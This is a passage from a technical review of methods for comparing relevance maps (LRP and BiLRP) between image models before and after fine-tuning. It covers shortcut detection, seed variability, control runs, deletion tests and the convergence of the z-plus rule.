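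Suppose fine-tuning doubles h₁ in the example and leaves h₂ alone. The embeddings become (6, 1) and (8, 2), and the similarity rises from 14 to 50. The relevance through h₁ is four times as large, because h₁ doubled for both images. All four pairs gain, including the two that match an object with a background. Those two pairs had zero relevance in the native model only because their contributions through h₁ and h₂ cancelled, so their gain doesn't mean that the model learned a new feature.

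Adding up each row of the table gives an ordinary relevance map for image A. In the example, the map goes from (12, 2) to (36, 14). The map is easier to display and compare than the table, but it doesn't show which regions matched.

### Why cosine similarity complicates the comparison

Doubling every number in a model's embeddings quadruples all its dot products, even though the relationships between images stay the same. Many applications therefore use cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two embeddings. Eberle and colleagues cover only dot products, so the extension to cosine similarity derived here is not from their paper.

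The embeddings' lengths also depend on the pixels, so it is unclear how to assign relevance to the lengths. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling an image's pixel values doubles its embedding but doesn't change the cosine. The gradient-times-input scores for that image's pixels would therefore add up to zero, as they do for layer normalisation. The simplest remedy is to treat the lengths as constants, as AttnLRP does with the standard deviation. Each entry in the BiLRP table is then divided by the product of the two lengths, and the entries add up to the cosine.

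This division can reverse the sign of D, as it does in the example:

| Pair | Native | Modified | D for dot product | D for cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object A, object B | 12 | 30 | +18 | −0.25 |
| Object A, background B | 0 | 6 | +6 | +0.12 |
| Background A, object B | 0 | 9 | +9 | +0.18 |
| Background A, background B | 2 | 5 | +3 | −0.04 |
| Total | 14 | 50 | +36 | +0.01 |

The match between the two objects accounts for more of the dot product but less of the cosine. The cosine column is the better guide if the application ranks images by cosine.

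Treating the lengths as constants also hides anything that makes the images different. Suppose the native embedding had a third number, equal to 4 for A and 0 for B. It would add nothing to the dot product, but it would lengthen A's embedding and lower the cosine from 0.99 to 0.61. If fine-tuning removed that number, the cosine relevance of every nonzero pair would grow by a factor of 1.6, but none of this change would be attributed to the pixels that had produced the number. The difference map should therefore be shown with the embedding lengths from both models.

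### Shortcuts in similarity maps

Eberle and colleagues used BiLRP to compare similarity at different layers of VGG-16, which is like comparing two models. On face photographs, relevance was concentrated on the eyes or nose at the last feature layer but covered more of the face at a middle layer. They suspected that the last layer had discarded too much detail for recognising people. Linear classifiers supported this on a dataset of 605 people, with 62% accuracy using the middle layer's features and 19% using the last layer's.

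They also found that the network rated some images as similar for the wrong reason. When they compared nearby frames from a video of a footballer taking a corner kick, a sizable part of the relevance lay on the motionless corner flag. The high similarity was therefore weaker evidence than it had seemed that the network could recognise the player despite his movement.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such shortcuts more widely in the 2024 preprint of *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. One of their models was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and captions. A classifier they trained on its embeddings to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. But it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 negative scans (40%) from one of the two data sources. BiLRP tables for pairs of COVID-positive scans showed that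 the scans' similarity came from text-like annotations in both images.

They then examined the original CLIP and two models trained without captions or labels, SimCLR and BarlowTwins. The latter two learn to give similar embeddings to differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same picture. For two photographs of garbage trucks, relevance lay on a logo in the corner for CLIP and on the truck for the other two models. For photographs of people with fish, relevance lay on the people in all three models.

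Kauffmann and colleagues checked these findings by training linear classifiers on the embeddings and testing them on pictures where the shortcut no longer helped. For the last column, they kept only pictures with people and rebalanced the classes.

| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo on every picture | Fish | Fish, people in every picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
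| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point only for CLIP, which agrees with the relevance maps. When the team removed the feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text, accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0%. Accuracy on the original truck pictures was 85.2%, so the removal did not reduce it.

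Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the shortcuts largely to the training methods. Text and faces help CLIP match pictures to captions, and a person in the centre of a picture often remains visible after cropping. PubMedCLIP may have inherited its use of text from CLIP, but the experiments don't establish this, because the researchers tested PubMedCLIP on X-rays and CLIP on everyday photographs. Running both models on the same X-rays would show whether fine-tuning strengthened the shortcut. The researchers also explained plain dot products, which depend on embedding length, so a before-and-after comparison would need to account for any change in length.

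### Before and after alignment with human judgments

Some researchers fine-tune image encoders so that their similarities match human judgments. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, describe a method called AligNet. It starts with an existing dataset in which people saw three pictures of objects and chose the odd one out. Training then has three stages:

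1. The researchers take a large pre-trained encoder as the teacher and learn a linear transformation of its embeddings, Wφ(x) + b. The transformation makes the teacher's similarities predict how likely people are to choose each picture.
2. They group ImageNet pictures by their transformed embeddings and form many new triplets, with two pictures from one group and one from another. The teacher supplies the similarities within each triplet.
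3. They fine-tune a different encoder to reproduce those similarities, with a penalty for moving far from its original weights.

On new triplets of broadly different objects, the original encoders agreed with the majority human choice 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. After fine-tuning, they agreed 66% to 69% of the time.

A linear alignment layer, like the teacher's in the first stage, can also be added to a frozen encoder. As in last-layer training, the features stay the same, so if relevance shifts from texture to context, the encoder must already have had features that responded to context. With LRP-0 at the alignment layer, the analyst can compute both BiLRP tables from the same feature maps. However, the constant b acts as a bias, so the pairs' relevance scores may not add up to the full similarity.

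*Analyzing the effect of human alignment using Bilinear Layer-wise relevance propagation*, a master's thesis from Aalto University, applies BiLRP to models with and without human alignment, including a ResNet50 with an alignment layer. Two of BiLRP's developers, Müller and Montavon, advised the thesis. Unaligned models tended to use narrow cues such as local texture, while aligned models used more of the surrounding context. In one representative case, the relevance of background features rose by roughly 5–10% with alignment.

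This is limited evidence for a general effect of alignment. The thesis's abstract doesn't name the dataset or state whether the increase is in raw relevance or relevance share. The distinction matters because, with plain dot products, an alignment layer that only made every embedding 2.5–5% longer would raise all positive relevance by about 5–10%.

By contrast, the conference abstract *Behavior-Guided Fine-Tuning Makes Vision Models More Human-Like in Social Perception* reports that fine-tuning on human similarity judgments of videos moved attention away from the background and towards people and their actions. That study used attention rollout, which combines attention maps across layers, so its results aren't directly comparable with BiLRP relevance.

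Before alignment, one encoder that Muttenthaler and colleagues studied placed lizards close to some plants and fruits, which they attribute to similar texture, colour or background. After alignment, lizards were closer to other animals. BiLRP could test this explanation. If it is right, a difference map for a lizard and a fruit should show that relevance fell for the pairs of regions that share those features.

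## Testing whether a difference is real

A difference map can mislead even when both models share every setting. The gains and losses might appear somewhere else if the engineers fine-tuned the native model again with a different random seed, so checking for this takes more training runs. Even gains and losses that come back in every run might not match how the two models respond when someone edits the picture, so the engineers also need to test both models on edited pictures.

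### How much maps vary between training runs

Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order and cropping of the training images and the starting weights of any new layer. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Repeating the fine-tuning with the same settings and a new seed often produces a model with nearly the same accuracy, but its relevance maps may differ.

Explanations can vary a lot between training runs. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that, on average, 40–60% of the most important units in text models differed from one seed to another. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) reports that networks with the same architecture learned different features when the seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate (the share of neurons randomly switched off during training) changed. Because the differences appeared with both gradient-based and perturbation-based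 explanations, the paper attributes them to the models rather than the explanation methods. Neither study used LRP. Models fine-tuned from the same original model may also vary less than models trained from scratch, because they share a starting point.

Some explanation methods add randomness, as SHAP often does by estimating Shapley values from samples. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates this randomness from that of training by changing the model's seed while fixing the explainer, and then the reverse. The model's seed generally caused more disagreement on two smaller datasets, and the explainer's seed caused more on two larger ones. LRP uses no random numbers, so it returns the same map for the same model every time, apart from rounding. Any variation between runs in an LRP comparison therefore comes from training.

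Eitel and Ritter (2019), in *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, examined how LRP results vary with the random seed in networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Crawford, Margalit and colleagues (2020), in *Validation and generalization of pixel-wise relevance in convolutional neural networks*, measured this variation in 20 VGG-16 networks fine-tuned to classify faces. Half were pre-trained on ImageNet and half on VGGFace, a collection of face photographs. Within each half, five networks learned to identify 101 people and five learned to classify gender. The five networks in each group differed only in the random starting weights of the final layer, and all 20 reached at least 98% accuracy.

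The LRP maps hardly changed with the starting weights, although they varied most among the ImageNet networks that classified gender. This is reassuring only for mild fine-tuning, because Crawford and colleagues trained a single layer and froze the rest, so all five networks in a group had identical features. Full fine-tuning can also change the features, so its maps could vary much more.

To compare a model before and after fine-tuning, the engineers should fine-tune it several times, compute a difference map for each run, and keep only runs with similar accuracy, because a failed run can have an odd map simply because its training failed. For example, *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French language model, 200 times on the same 8,000 texts, then selected 100 models whose accuracy did not differ significantly and correlated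 their explanations.

Each of the resulting difference maps subtracts the same native map, so any quirk of that map recurs in all of them and looks like a reproducible effect when they are compared. If the native map and two modified maps varied independently and by the same amount, the two difference maps would still have a correlation of about 0.5. The shared map matters most when the native model needed a new final layer, since that layer also depends on a seed. The remedy is to train several versions of that layer and use a different one in each comparison.

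### Control fine-tuning

Repeated runs can show that an effect recurs, but not which part of the training caused it, since almost any further training will shift relevance somewhat. If engineers suspect that watermarks in the new pictures taught the model a shortcut, they could fine-tune the native model again on the same pictures without watermarks, or with watermarks spread evenly over the classes, as Clark and colleagues did with their cats and dogs. If the watermark's corner gains as much relevance in this control run as it did in the first, the link between watermark and class can't be the cause.

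Subtracting the control's difference map from the main one gives

D_main − D_control = (R_main − R_native) − (R_control − R_native) = R_main − R_control

The original model's relevance map cancels out, so the effect of the suspected ingredient is the difference between the maps of two fine-tuned models, and quirks in the original model's map don't affect it.

Training a model on shuffled labels is a more general control. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared explanations of the same test images from networks trained on true labels and networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. The networks trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing on new images. Yet the paper warns that an analyst could mistake their gradient-times-input maps for a handwritten digit for legitimate explanations. LRP-0 gives the same maps as gradient times input in a ReLU network, so the warning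 applies to it too. A model trained on shuffled labels may have logits of a very different size from the main model's, so the analyst should rescale the maps before comparing them.

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, used a control of this kind to study human-like attention. He fine-tuned the attention layers of ViT-B/16 so that its attention maps resembled maps of where people looked in 10,000 photographs. A second loss kept the model's final image representation close to the original. For the control, he repeated the procedure but paired each photograph with another photograph's map. The control model could still learn general habits of human viewing, such as looking at the centre, but not what people looked at in a particular scene.

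The results come from attention rollout, not LRP. The first two rows of the table give differences in attention density, and the last gives the change in entropy. Entropy is lower when attention is more concentrated.

| Measure | Original | Control | Tuned | Part of the shift the control also made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for people and animals | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.029 | About 50% |
| Preference for small objects | −0.007 | −0.0004 | 0.009 | About 41% |
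| Change in entropy (bits) | 0 | −0.012 | −0.043 | About 28% |

The last column, calculated here from his figures, suggests that between a quarter and a half of the shift came from training on fixation maps of any kind. Without the control, a reader could easily have attributed the whole shift to the model learning where people look in each scene.

The training loss directly rewarded human-like attention maps, so the study shows that fine-tuning can change a map, but not that it can change what the classification depends on. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed practically the same. The result didn't carry over to a ResNet-50, for which Knights used Grad-CAM. The correlation between its maps and human fixations fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%.

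### Counting images and counting runs

Both models process the same images, so a paired test is appropriate. Pairing removes the variation from some images having more background than others. For each image, the analyst computes one number, such as the change in the background's relevance share, then tests whether the average across images differs from zero. A bootstrap does this by resampling the images many times and recording how much the average varies.

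With thousands of images, almost any difference is statistically significant. Knights tested the preference for people and animals on 2,619 images, enough for an average difference of 0.04 standard deviations to give p < 0.05. The size of the effect matters more than its significance, and it should be reported in units that a reader can judge.

A small p-value over images also doesn't show that the difference would hold across other training runs. Knights compared one tuned model with one control, made with one shuffle. His tests establish that these two models differ on photographs of this kind, but not that the fixation maps caused the difference, because a second control with another seed might have been closer to the tuned model or further from it. For a claim about the training recipe, the sample size is the number of training runs.

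Suppose a team makes five main runs and five control runs, averages the background's relevance gain over images within each run, and gets these values:

- Main: 2.1, 1.8, 2.4, 1.9, 2.3
- Control: 1.4, 1.7, 1.2, 1.6, 1.6

The main runs average 2.1 and the control runs 1.5, so the ingredient under study accounts for a gain of about 0.6. Every main run exceeds every control run. If the ingredient had no effect, all 252 ways of dividing the ten runs into two groups of five would be equally likely. Only one of them gives this ordering, so p is 1/252, or about 0.004. With three runs of each kind there are only 20 divisions, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05 and three seeds are barely enough for this test, however many images the team has.

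Testing every pixel separately also produces false positives. A map of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so about 2,500 would pass a 5% threshold by chance. It is better to choose a few regions in advance, or to find them on half of the images and test them on the other half.

### Deleting pixels from both models' input

A difference that passes these tests is reproducible, but it could still be an artifact of the propagation rule. Removing the set of pixels in question, S, provides a check. Each model's drop is its score on the full image minus its score without S. The modified model's drop minus the native model's drop can then be compared with the sum of D over S.

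In the worked example, fine-tuning changed the small network's output from 2h₁ + h₂ to h₁ + 3h₂. Deleting a pixel here means setting it to zero.

| Deleted | Native score | Modified score | Difference in drops | D under LRP-0 | D under z-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background (x₂) | 7 → 6 | 6 → 8 | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| Object (x₁) | 7 → 2 | 6 → 1 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Both | 7 → 0 | 6 → 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

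Deleting the background pixel lowers the native score by 1 and raises the modified score by 2, a difference of −3, which only LRP-0 gives correctly. Deleting the object pixel lowers both scores by 5, a difference of 0, which only z-plus gives correctly. A researcher who tested only one pixel would conclude that one rule is correct and the other wrong. Deleting both pixels can't distinguish the rules, because conservation guarantees that both match the total.

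The order of deletion explains the disagreement. If the background is deleted first and the object second, the differences in drops are −3 and then +2, which are the LRP-0 values. If the object is deleted first, they are 0 and then −1, which are the z-plus values. Each map is correct for one order of deletion. The exact match is specific to this network, but single deletions can't rank the rules in general, because the pixels interact and a map has to divide their joint effect somehow.

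Partially deleting the object, by dimming it from 2 to 1, lowers the native score by 3 and the modified score by 4. This difference of +1 is half the difference LRP-0 assigns to the whole pixel. Dimming it from 1 to 0 gives a difference of −1, because h₂ has already reached zero and the modified model depends more heavily on h₂. The two differences cancel, so complete deletion lowers both scores equally. LRP-0 describes the network accurately as long as the same neurons stay active, but complete deletion often switches some off.

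A test of whether fine-tuning changed a model's reliance on part of the input should remove that part. For example, if a paper's claim is that fine-tuning made a model rely less on the background when a horse is present, the test should remove the background and leave the horse. If this has the same effect on both models, a drop in the background's relevance isn't evidence for the claim, whichever LRP rule produced it.

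On real images, the pixels that gained the most relevance and those that lost the most need separate tests. Removing the first group should lower the modified model's logit more than the native model's, and removing the second should do the opposite. Ranking pixels by the absolute value of D mixes the two groups, so their effects can cancel. Crawford and colleagues had a similar problem with single maps because they masked pixels by absolute relevance. Among the ImageNet networks that classified gender, accuracy rose slightly when the masks covered 31.6% of the pixels, which they attribute to the uneven mix of positive and negative relevance among the removed pixels.

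### Artefacts of deletion

Removing pixels from an image makes it unlike anything in the training set. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, point out that accuracy may therefore fall because the image is unusual, not because the missing pixels were important. Retraining would bring such images into the training set, but it would also produce a different model from the one under study.

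Comparing two models removes this artefact only if both respond to deleted patches in the same way, and fine-tuning may have changed the response. For example, if the fine-tuning code blanked out random rectangles to make training harder, the fine-tuned model will tolerate grey patches better than the original. Its drops will be smaller everywhere, and an analyst who ignored this would conclude that it relies less on every region. To correct for this, the analyst can delete random patches of the same size and shape from both models' inputs, measure the general difference in tolerance, and subtract it.

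The result also depends on the replacement value. Setting the background pixel in the small network to 0.5 instead of 0 halves the difference in drops to −1.5. Black, the average colour, a blurred copy and a plausible fill are all defensible choices, so we should put little trust in a result that holds for only one of them. Realistic edits are usually better than blanking out a region. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the copyright tag out of horse pictures and pasted it onto a car, the edited images still looked like ordinary photographs.

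A random ranking of pixels is an easy baseline to beat. In *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), maps from a ResNet34 with randomized weights did slightly better on deletion tests than maps made of noise, even though the network had learned nothing. Two more demanding baselines for a difference map are the difference map from a control run and the native model's own relevance map. Deleting the top pixels in the native model's map will probably hurt both models, so it shouldn't separate them.

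### Masking one model's input with another model's map

Crawford and colleagues also used deletion to test whether LRP maps are interchangeable between models. They took 101 front-facing photographs, masked the pixels that were most relevant in one network's map, and gave the masked photographs to a second network. They recorded accuracy as the masks grew and computed the area under the accuracy curve. A larger area means that the second network stayed more accurate, so the masks covered fewer of the pixels it needed.

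Masks from a network with a different random start did about as much damage as a network's own masks (p = 0.19 for identity and 0.77 for gender). Masks from a network with the same pre-training but fine-tuned on the other task also did damage statistically indistinguishable from that of a network's own masks. Crawford and colleagues connect this to fine-tuning having changed only one layer. With five networks in each group, the tests could have missed modest differences.

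Pre-training mattered more. For three of the four kinds of network, masks from a network with different pre-training did significantly less damage. The exception was the ImageNet networks that classified gender, which had the irregular accuracy curve. The maps fit this result, since VGGFace networks relied more on the eyes and nose, and ImageNet networks placed more relevance on hair. *How to Probe* found nearly the reverse, that how the final layer was trained affected maps more than pre-training did. The two findings may be compatible, because Crawford and colleagues changed the final layer's task and starting weights but otherwise trained it the same way each time.

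The same exchange of masks works for a native and a modified model. If masks from the native map damage the modified model as much as masks from its own map do, the modified model probably still relies most on the same pixels, even if the difference map shows changes in many places. But the test depends only on which pixels rank highest by absolute relevance, so it would miss a pixel that changed from supporting a class to opposing it, or a shift in relevance between two regions that both already ranked near the top.

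### Models with a known difference

Control runs show what a difference map looks like when the ingredient under study is absent. Testing whether the map would reveal a real change in what a model uses is just as important. Yang and Kim built a test for this by pasting objects from 10 classes into photographs of 10 kinds of scene, producing 100,000 images. They fine-tuned one copy of an ImageNet-trained ResNet50 to name the object and another to name the scene.

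They confirmed by deletion that the copies use different parts of the image. Without the objects, the object classifier's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about what guessing would give, while the scene classifier's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. With the scenes greyed out, the scene classifier fell to 9.8%. A sound attribution method should therefore assign the object much more importance in the first model than in the second. Their model contrast score measures this:

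MCS = G(f_object) − G(f_scene)

G is the average attribution inside the object's outline over images that the model classifies correctly, after scaling each map from 0 to 1. The score is in effect the average of a difference map over one region.

TCAV had the highest score, with Grad-CAM close behind. TCAV measures sensitivity to a concept such as "dog" and doesn't produce a pixel map. Guided backpropagation assigned similar importance to the object in both models. Yang and Kim found it hard to tell by eye which methods were better.

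A second test used ten scene classifiers, trained with a dog pasted into every picture of some scene classes, from one class for the first classifier to all ten for the last. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every class had them, accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM and TCAV scores followed these drops closely, while scores from the other methods, including gradient times input, changed much less.

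Yang and Kim didn't test LRP. Their result for gradient times input is discouraging for LRP-0, but they kept only positive values and rescaled each map separately, and both steps discard information that a signed difference map keeps. Anyone planning a comparison could run the same test with their own LRP settings, summing D over the object. If the map fails to show a difference this large, its failure to show a subtler one isn't evidence that the models are the same. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, as Yang and Kim acknowledge, because pasted objects are simpler than the cues in natural photographs.

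Their work also gives a reason to compare two maps instead of relying on one. They pasted a dog into images and adjusted its pixels until adding it barely changed the network's logits. Most methods, including gradient times input, still assigned much more importance to that area in over 80% of the images. A false signal that comes from the image will tend to appear in both models' maps, so subtracting one map from the other can remove part of it.

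### Whether comparing explanations is enough

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) propose general standards for explaining how an update changed a model. Their position paper concerns large language models, but the framework doesn't depend on the type of model. It starts from a measurable behaviour, such as the percentage of urgent cases in which a model advises immediate medical care. If an update changes that measure by more than a threshold set for the application, there is a shift to explain. The explanation should then take both models and the update as inputs, and account for the shift itself.

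Of their ten requirements, five apply directly to difference maps. The two explanations must use matched conditions. The changes they reveal should be associated with the shift in behaviour, and changes that also occur where behaviour stayed the same should count for less. By that standard, the shifts in highlighting that Elangovan and Ting found on correctly classified X-rays explain little. The explanation must also be robust to new seeds and small changes in the input, and it must not appear after a placebo intervention. Finally, it must make causal predictions that an experiment could refute.

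In their main example, they fine-tuned a small language model on bad medical advice. On 93 urgent prompts, the original model recommended urgent care 29.0% of the time, and the fine-tuned model 10.8%. A placebo model, trained in the same way on correct advice, did so 36.6% of the time, which wasn't significantly different from the original. They used McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where two models gave different answers to test whether the changes went mostly in one direction. The test works equally well for comparing a classifier before and after fine-tuning.

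They then subtracted attributions computed with integrated gradients. For the prompt they show, "headache" had the highest attribution in the fine-tuned model, but "mild" had gained the most with all three training seeds. They call this evidence "primarily correlational". The placebo comparison covers the urgent-care rate but not the attribution to "mild", so the finding is incomplete by their own standard.

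For causal evidence, they used activation patching, copying the outputs of one late layer from the original model into the fine-tuned one as it wrote its answers. This raised the urgent-care rate from 10.8% to 22.6%, while copying an early layer didn't help. Activation patching tests where in a network a change lies, which pixel deletion can't do. In the small network, copying the native hidden layer into the modified model would change nothing, because fine-tuning altered only the output weights.

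In their revised paper, Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that existing methods "merely compare independent explanations" and so fail to explain the transition between two models. Part of this objection doesn't hold for LRP, because the joined-network derivation means that a difference map explains the change itself, at least for one image and one output. They also accept subtraction as the simplest case of their framework, if it meets the other requirements.

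Their argument for those requirements is strong, because the derivation doesn't supply them. The joined network doesn't determine which propagation rule to use, and it contains no information about training. Two datasets that produced the same weights would give identical difference maps, so the map can't show which part of the training caused the difference.

Another of their experiments shows how easy it is to answer that question wrongly. They added the words "but it's probably something serious" to each urgent prompt for a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. The original model then recommended urgent care significantly more often, while the model fine-tuned on bad advice hardly changed its recommendations. But a placebo model fine-tuned on creative writing, with no medical content, also showed no significant change, and the two fine-tuned models were statistically indistinguishable. The experiment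 therefore doesn't show that the bad advice in particular made the model insensitive to alarming language.

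## Model changes that pixel maps miss or misstate

A difference map can be close to zero everywhere even when fine-tuning has changed how the model uses the picture. Some propagation rules barely carry changes in the later layers down to the pixels. A model can also switch from one feature of a region to another, such as from its shape to its colour, without changing the relevance of any pixel.

### Maps that ignore the later layers

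*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced the usual check for this problem, the weight-randomisation test. The tester replaces trained weights with random ones and recomputes the map for the same image. In the cascading version, the randomisation starts at the output layer and moves down one layer at a time. Another version randomises a single layer and keeps the rest. If the map stays the same while the network's answers become meaningless, it can't be explaining those answers. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), testers measure the similarity of the maps by rank correlation, SSIM and the correlation between histograms of their gradients. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at each layer during the backward pass, failed the test.

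Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that z-plus fails too. When they randomised convolutional layers in VGG-16, the z-plus maps stayed almost the same. The maps also barely changed when they kept the weights and changed the class. For one picture, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", scaled to run from 0 to 1, differed by a total of only 0.0004. Over 200 ImageNet pictures, z-plus maps for the correct class and for a random class had an SSIM very close to 1, while methods without the fault scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

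Explaining a different class is equivalent to replacing the weights of the output neuron. If the maps for cat and dog are the same, replacing the final layer could also leave the map unchanged.

The small network shows the cause. Under z-plus, h₁ passes two-thirds of its relevance to the object pixel and h₂ passes all of it. The object's share of the map therefore lies between 67% and 100%, whatever the output weights are. Now insert a layer of two neurons before the output:

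k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂) = 4

k₂ = ReLU(h₁ + 3h₂) = 6

The object receives 75% of the relevance that starts at k₁ and 83% of the relevance that starts at k₂. Any mixture of the two falls in between, so one extra layer narrows the range from 33 percentage points to 8. Further layers can't widen it, and most will narrow it.

Suppose the native model outputs k₁ and the fine-tuned model outputs k₂. Near this image, k₁ equals 2x₁, so the background pixel x₂ has no effect on the native score. But k₂ equals 4x₁ − 2x₂, so increasing x₂ now lowers the class score.

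| Rule | Native map | Modified map | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (4, 0) | (8, −2) | (4, −2) |
| z-plus | (3, 1) | (5, 1) | (2, 0) |

The z-plus difference map shows zero at the background, although the background's role is what changed.

Sixt and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Z-plus multiplies the relevance by a matrix of non-negative shares at each layer. The product of an infinite sequence of such matrices converges to a rank-one matrix if the matrices approach a limit with no zero columns and no two orthogonal columns. A rank-one matrix turns every input into a multiple of the same vector, so once the product has converged, the layers above can rescale the whole map or reverse its sign, but they can't change its pattern. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. Convolutions converge more slowly because each neuron is connected to only a small neighbourhood.

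The consequence for difference maps follows directly, though the derivation here isn't from their paper. Suppose fine-tuning changed only the upper layers, and the shared lower layers have converged on a pattern c whose values sum to 1. If both maps conserve relevance, the native map is f_native · c and the modified map is f_modified · c, so

D = (f_modified − f_native) · c

The difference map then has the same pattern as the native map, scaled so that its values add up to the change in the logit. With relevance shares, it is zero everywhere. Both results hold regardless of what the new upper layers do, and last-layer training changes only those layers. Full fine-tuning can also change c, so D will usually not be empty, but will mostly reflect changes in the early layers.

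### The case against the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom helped develop LRP, reply to this criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They accept that changing a model's weights should change its maps, but argue that a bigger change in the maps doesn't mean the method is better.

One of their objections is that a method that returned random dots would do extremely well. They prove that, if the two maps aren't negatively correlated, the expected SSIM is lowest when the maps are uncorrelated. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps explain why gradient times input, and so LRP-0, looks so sensitive to the weights.

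Randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map stays blank there. In one experiment, randomising a convolution in the last group of layers of a ResNet-34 left the logits clearly correlated with the original ones, because the skip connection carried the old signal around the random layer. The part of the LRP map that came from relevance passing through the skip connection correctly stayed almost the same.

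Neurons with strong outputs also tend to contribute more even when the weights are random. If one group of neurons has outputs at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, the weaker group contributes more at most about 3% of the time, according to the paper's formula.

Finally, they compared the methods with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They blurred the 30 regions with the highest scores in each map and recorded how far the class score fell. Several versions of LRP, and even guided backpropagation, clearly beat gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

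These are good reasons not to rank methods by the randomisation test, and Binder and colleagues recommend using it only to check whether the weights have any effect on the map. But the convergence result doesn't depend on that test, because Sixt and colleagues also measured convergence in networks with their trained weights intact. They started the backward pass from two random sets of relevance values and compared the relevance that reached the lower layers. A cosine similarity of 1 means the starting values had no influence on the pattern. Z-plus reached at least 0.99 on every network they tried, and its median exceeded 0.999999 on a network with only six layers. LRP-0 didn't converge on the same networks, so strong neuron outputs alone can't explain the convergence.

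The occlusion result also doesn't establish that the maps can show how two models differ. A map can score well by marking the horse, which probably matters to both the native and the modified model. The same rule could therefore explain each model acceptably and still miss the difference between them.

Later work makes the test look even less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that its outcome depends on the task and the images, and that guided backpropagation passes on tasks designed to control for this. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that maps from such rules show which input information a network used, rather than giving each input a score. If so, the values in these maps shouldn't be read as contributions to a logit, and subtracting one model's map from the other's doesn't show how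 much each input contributed to the change in the logit.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats failures like this one as the result of researchers' unstated choices, including modified backpropagation rules, and recommends reporting those choices.

Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map highlights the right place. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested 11 networks with five attribution methods, none of them LRP. Pre-training usually made the maps depend more on the learned weights, but it didn't consistently make them match the regions experts had outlined.

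### Which rules avoid the problem

Sixt and colleagues tested several versions of LRP on two large networks:

| Rule | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 in every layer | No convergence | No convergence |
| z-plus | Converges | Converges |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2 and β = 1 | Converges | Converges |
| Alpha-beta, α = 5 and β = 4 | Converges less strongly | Converges considerably |
| LRP-0 in fully connected layers, alpha-beta in convolutions | Partly avoids it | Converges |

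The mixture in the last row is close to what LRP's developers recommend. On VGG-16, which has three fully connected layers, it made the maps respond to randomisation, but only coarsely. The upper layers could brighten or dim whole areas without changing the fine detail within them. On ResNet-50, the mixture didn't help, because that network has only one fully connected layer and its late convolutions work on a 7 by 7 grid. Even small filters soon cover most of a grid that size.

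Negative relevance helps because contributions that cancel can expose small differences between similar patterns. In the example with k₁ and k₂, an output of 2k₁ − k₂ has a score of 2. With LRP-0 at the output and z-plus below it, the map is (1, 1), so the object's share is 50%, well outside the earlier range. However, if k₁ and k₂ had exactly the same pattern, no combination of them could produce a new one, so changing the rule only at the top isn't enough once the layers below have converged.

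Sixt and colleagues didn't test LRP-γ, but it approaches z-plus as γ grows, so a larger γ should make it less sensitive to the later layers. This suggests using a small γ in the upper convolutions when comparing models, even if the maps are somewhat noisier.

Researchers can check their settings by propagating random relevance from the lowest layer that fine-tuning changed down to the input. If the resulting maps all have the same pattern, an empty difference map is no evidence that the models agree. Stopping the backward pass at a middle layer may then help, because the relevance passes through fewer matrices. The map will be coarser, but it may still show a difference that disappears closer to the input.

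### Same pixels, different feature

Suppose a model recognises a bird by the shape of its head, and fine-tuning teaches it to use the head's colour instead. Both models depend on the same pixels. If the relevance of the head is the same in both, D is zero there, even though the fine-tuned model may fail on black-and-white photographs.

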